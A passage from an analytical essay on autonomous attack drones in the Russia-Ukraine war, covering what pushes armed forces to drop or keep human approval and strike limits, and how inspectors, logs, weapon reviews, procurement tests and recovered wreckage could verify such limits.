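Jamming is the most direct pressure on armed forces to drop human approval, because a drone that needs permission for each strike cannot attack once it loses its link. *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports* (Thomas, 2026) relays a report in *The Atlantic* of a Ukrainian plan for drones that could identify targets despite jamming. The report relied on two anonymous sources, and a Ukrainian presidential official denied that the project existed. Preparations reportedly stopped in July 2026.

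The reported numbers also show why a shortage of operators matters. If a pilot needed twenty minutes to guide each drone through its final approach, a thousand drones would take 333 hours of work, or about 42 pilots on eight-hour shifts, even if the drones arrived at regular intervals. If they all arrived together, the force would need a thousand pilots.

Large attacks also push defenders toward autonomy. Ukraine has used new interceptors against Shaheds, the one-way attack drones that Russia launches at its cities, and Ukrainian News' *Interceptor drones that autonomously shoot down Shahed scaled up in Ukraine* gives a faster response to massive attacks as a reason for their autonomy. The system automates 95% of an interception, but an operator still selects the target, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*. A June 2026 article in Small Wars Journal describes a battery of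 64 interceptors in development that will need people only at the last step, and only "for now."

Competition can spread a practice before any government has approved it. Small Wars Journal argues that commanders may come to see removing people from the decision as a practical necessity, and that the first state to normalize autonomous killing will change what others expect. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting. Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI, memory and war, told UNITED24 Media that he expects a country fighting for its existence to use whatever means it can.

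These pressures affect some limits more than others. Jamming makes it harder for operators to give approval during flight, but doesn't affect a time window or boundary loaded before launch. Mass attacks make a defender want to permit more engagements, but give no reason to allow targets other than incoming drones. Competition weakens limits the most, because a commander who believes the enemy has abandoned a limit may drop it even when keeping it would be no disadvantage.

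### What pushes forces to keep them

Armed forces also have selfish reasons to limit their weapons. A drone that attacks everything it detects, and that nobody can call back, will attack its own side's soldiers if it drifts over their trench. The Ukrainian unit near Bakhmut needed an area limit for that reason alone. Because a fixed area goes out of date as the front moves, commanders also have a reason to keep the time window short.

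Cost also gives armed forces a reason to keep to limits. A drone is wasted if it dives at a decoy or at a truck that another drone has already destroyed, so a force with few drones wants narrow target profiles and some way to avoid duplicate strikes. Tom's Hardware reports that one academic concluded the Bakhmut test must have shown the military value of keeping people involved. That is plausible if ten drones hit only two soldiers and a truck, but nobody can be sure without knowing what piloted drones would have achieved there.

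Commanders also want predictable weapons. An officer planning an infantry advance behind a drone attack has to know when the drones will stop striking. A time limit sets that moment, whereas a swarm that might keep hunting for another half hour could delay the advance or hit the infantry. Allies fighting together need the same predictability, and an article in Small Wars Journal warns that highly autonomous American systems could cause friction in joint operations if the partners have no common standards.

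But self-interest protects civilians only by accident. A commander worried about friendly fire will keep the strike area away from friendly trenches, but may move it over an enemy-held village. Commanders who want to save money will try not to waste drones on empty trucks, but cost gives them no reason to spare a family living beside a valuable radar. Civilians in these places depend on the law and on somebody's willingness to enforce it.

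### What an inspector can count

Suppose an inspector visits a base and finds forty reusable drones with four munitions each. The inspector can weigh the charges and count the munitions, and so confirm a maximum of 160 strikes per launch. If the commander says the software allows only ten strikes, the inspector has to take that on trust, because a swarm with permission for ten strikes looks the same as one with permission for 160. The cap may be a single number in a file, which somebody can change in seconds once the inspector has left.

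Inspecting a drone's software would give only brief assurance. An inspector could compute a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with the fingerprint of an approved version. A match would show only that the drone held the approved program that day. The cap might still be stored in a separate mission file that changes with every flight, so the same program could run with a cap of ten one day and 10,000 the next. States are also unlikely to let an adversary's inspectors study the code that guides their weapons, since it could reveal how to defeat them.

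Physical limits are easier to check than software limits, but they also have gaps. An inspector who counts forty drones at one base doesn't know how many are stored elsewhere, or how many the force will launch together. Munition racks can be changed, but if the drone's design allows only one munition, an inspector can confirm that limit without reading any code. States that want limits their rivals can verify therefore have to accept cruder ones, which may rule out some lawful missions.

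Outsiders can also learn from the parts a weapon lacks. Investigators concluded that nobody was controlling the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia partly because the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. An antenna would have been much weaker evidence of human control, because a drone with a working link may still choose its own targets.

### Logs, weapon reviews and procurement tests

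Governments and courts can draw on other evidence, and each kind answers a different question.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who could rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Strike log | Which limits the crew loaded and when each drone struck | The force's own command; a court that obtains an authentic copy |
| Weapon review | Whether the design can comply with the law in its expected use | The government that carried it out; others only if it publishes the review |
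| Procurement test | How the tested version performed in a set scenario | The buyer, and auditors with access to the results |
| Wreckage | What equipment and software a drone carried | Whoever recovers it, and courts that trust their handling of it |

A log is the most useful of these for checking a cap on strikes because it can record the count. But a one-way drone destroys its memory when it strikes, and under jamming it can't send a copy of the log back first. According to Small Wars Journal, such weapons are likely to leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations easier to deny. Castellanos-Jankiewicz considers it impossible to verify what a jammed drone saw or targeted, even after the strike.

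A record of munitions issued and returned is worth keeping because it can help investigators check a cap on the number of strikes even if the drones' own logs are lost. Suppose a crew launches forty drones with one munition each, and twenty-five return with their munitions unused. The swarm can't have made more than fifteen strikes, whatever its software recorded. Investigators might then find twelve impact sites. If the cap was ten, that suggests a breach, although two of the sites could come from armed drones that crashed or were shot down.

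The force that keeps a log can also rewrite it. As a safeguard, the force could deposit a sealed copy of the mission settings with a neutral body before launch, or just a digital fingerprint of the file if the settings are secret. Investigators who later obtained the force's own file could compare it with the deposit to check that nobody had changed it since the attack. They still couldn't be certain that the crew had loaded the same settings onto the drones.

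Weapon reviews happen long before a commander chooses a cap. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. A reviewer could examine whether a swarm's counter still works when the swarm splits, and refuse approval if it doesn't. But the reviewer can't know which cap a commander will choose five years later. Software updates make review harder because the weapon in service may soon differ from the one the lawyers approved. Small Wars Journal observes that the military institutions that write rules for equipment, buy it and maintain it never planned for a software update that greatly expands what the equipment can do a week later.

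Procurement gives a government more leverage, since it can refuse to pay. A Ukrainian test shows the strength of this method and what it can leave out. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes how seven companies competed with guidance systems for drones carrying at least 2 kg. Each drone flew two kilometres, found a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and attacked it with the pilot's hands off the controls. To pass, a company had to hit the vehicle in two of three attempts, and six did.

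Everyone competed in the same scenario under clear criteria, which is good practice, but a system could pass without being very reliable. One that hits half the time has an even chance of getting at least two hits in three attempts. The published criteria reward only hits. They don't test whether the drone ignores a civilian vehicle, stays within a boundary or stops when ordered. The ministry says that a person still decides on each strike, which makes those omissions less serious as long as that remains true. It also reported that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year, so a growing number of strikes depends on that human decision.

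A buyer who cared about limits could add such trials cheaply, but would need many. A drone that attacked a forbidden vehicle half the time would still pass three trials in a row one time in eight. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, the buyer would need 59 trials without a failure, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials.

The Zaporizhzhia wreckage gave investigators evidence which no treaty had required Russia to hand over. Meduza reports that some of the drones failed to detonate and that the computer in the one that killed the three civilians was not encrypted. Ukrainian experts could view the stored terrain images and the code showing which kinds of targets the drone had been trained to recognise. All this came from one party to the war, but Nvidia helped to confirm part of it by identifying the small computer, which it makes, from photographs.

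Investigators can't count on being able to read a drone's code again, since encryption would be an obvious response and forces have good military reasons to use it. The code also showed what the drone could recognise, but not everything its operators had ordered, so it might not reveal a cap on strikes even if one existed.

### Whether an unverifiable limit is worth having

A sceptic can argue that if nobody can check a limit, only honest forces will obey it, which puts them at a disadvantage. This objection matters most when rivals are bargaining. A state that fears a surprise attack by 10,000 drones gains little from a promise that the drones' software will stop at ten. It would do better to negotiate over numbers it can count, such as launchers or large stocks of munitions.

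Limits meant to protect civilians don't depend on that kind of trust. Much of IHL is just as hard to verify in advance, since no inspector can see how much civilian harm a commander will expect from an attack next month. States still train soldiers to follow it, and lawyers use it to stop attacks. A required cap would work the same way inside a force that wanted to comply. An engineer could refuse to release software that ignores the cap, and an operator who saw somebody raise it without authority would know it was wrong. If Kokhanovskyy is right about why his project stalled, Ukraine's restriction worked this way without foreign inspectors.

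A rule requiring commanders to set and record limits would also give investigators something easier to prove. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to face prosecution, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. Under such a rule, investigators would need to show only that the commander launched the swarm with no area limit or kept no record of one, not that the commander meant to kill a particular family. That breach might lead to military discipline or state responsibility rather than a war crimes conviction, depending on how states wrote the rule.

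The evidence may take years to appear. The Bakhmut test stayed out of public view for about two years, until someone involved talked about it. A soldier who leaves the army or a prosecutor who obtains a mission file may reveal other cases even later. A mission file with the area field left blank would be evidence against the person who approved the launch only if a rule had required a limit.
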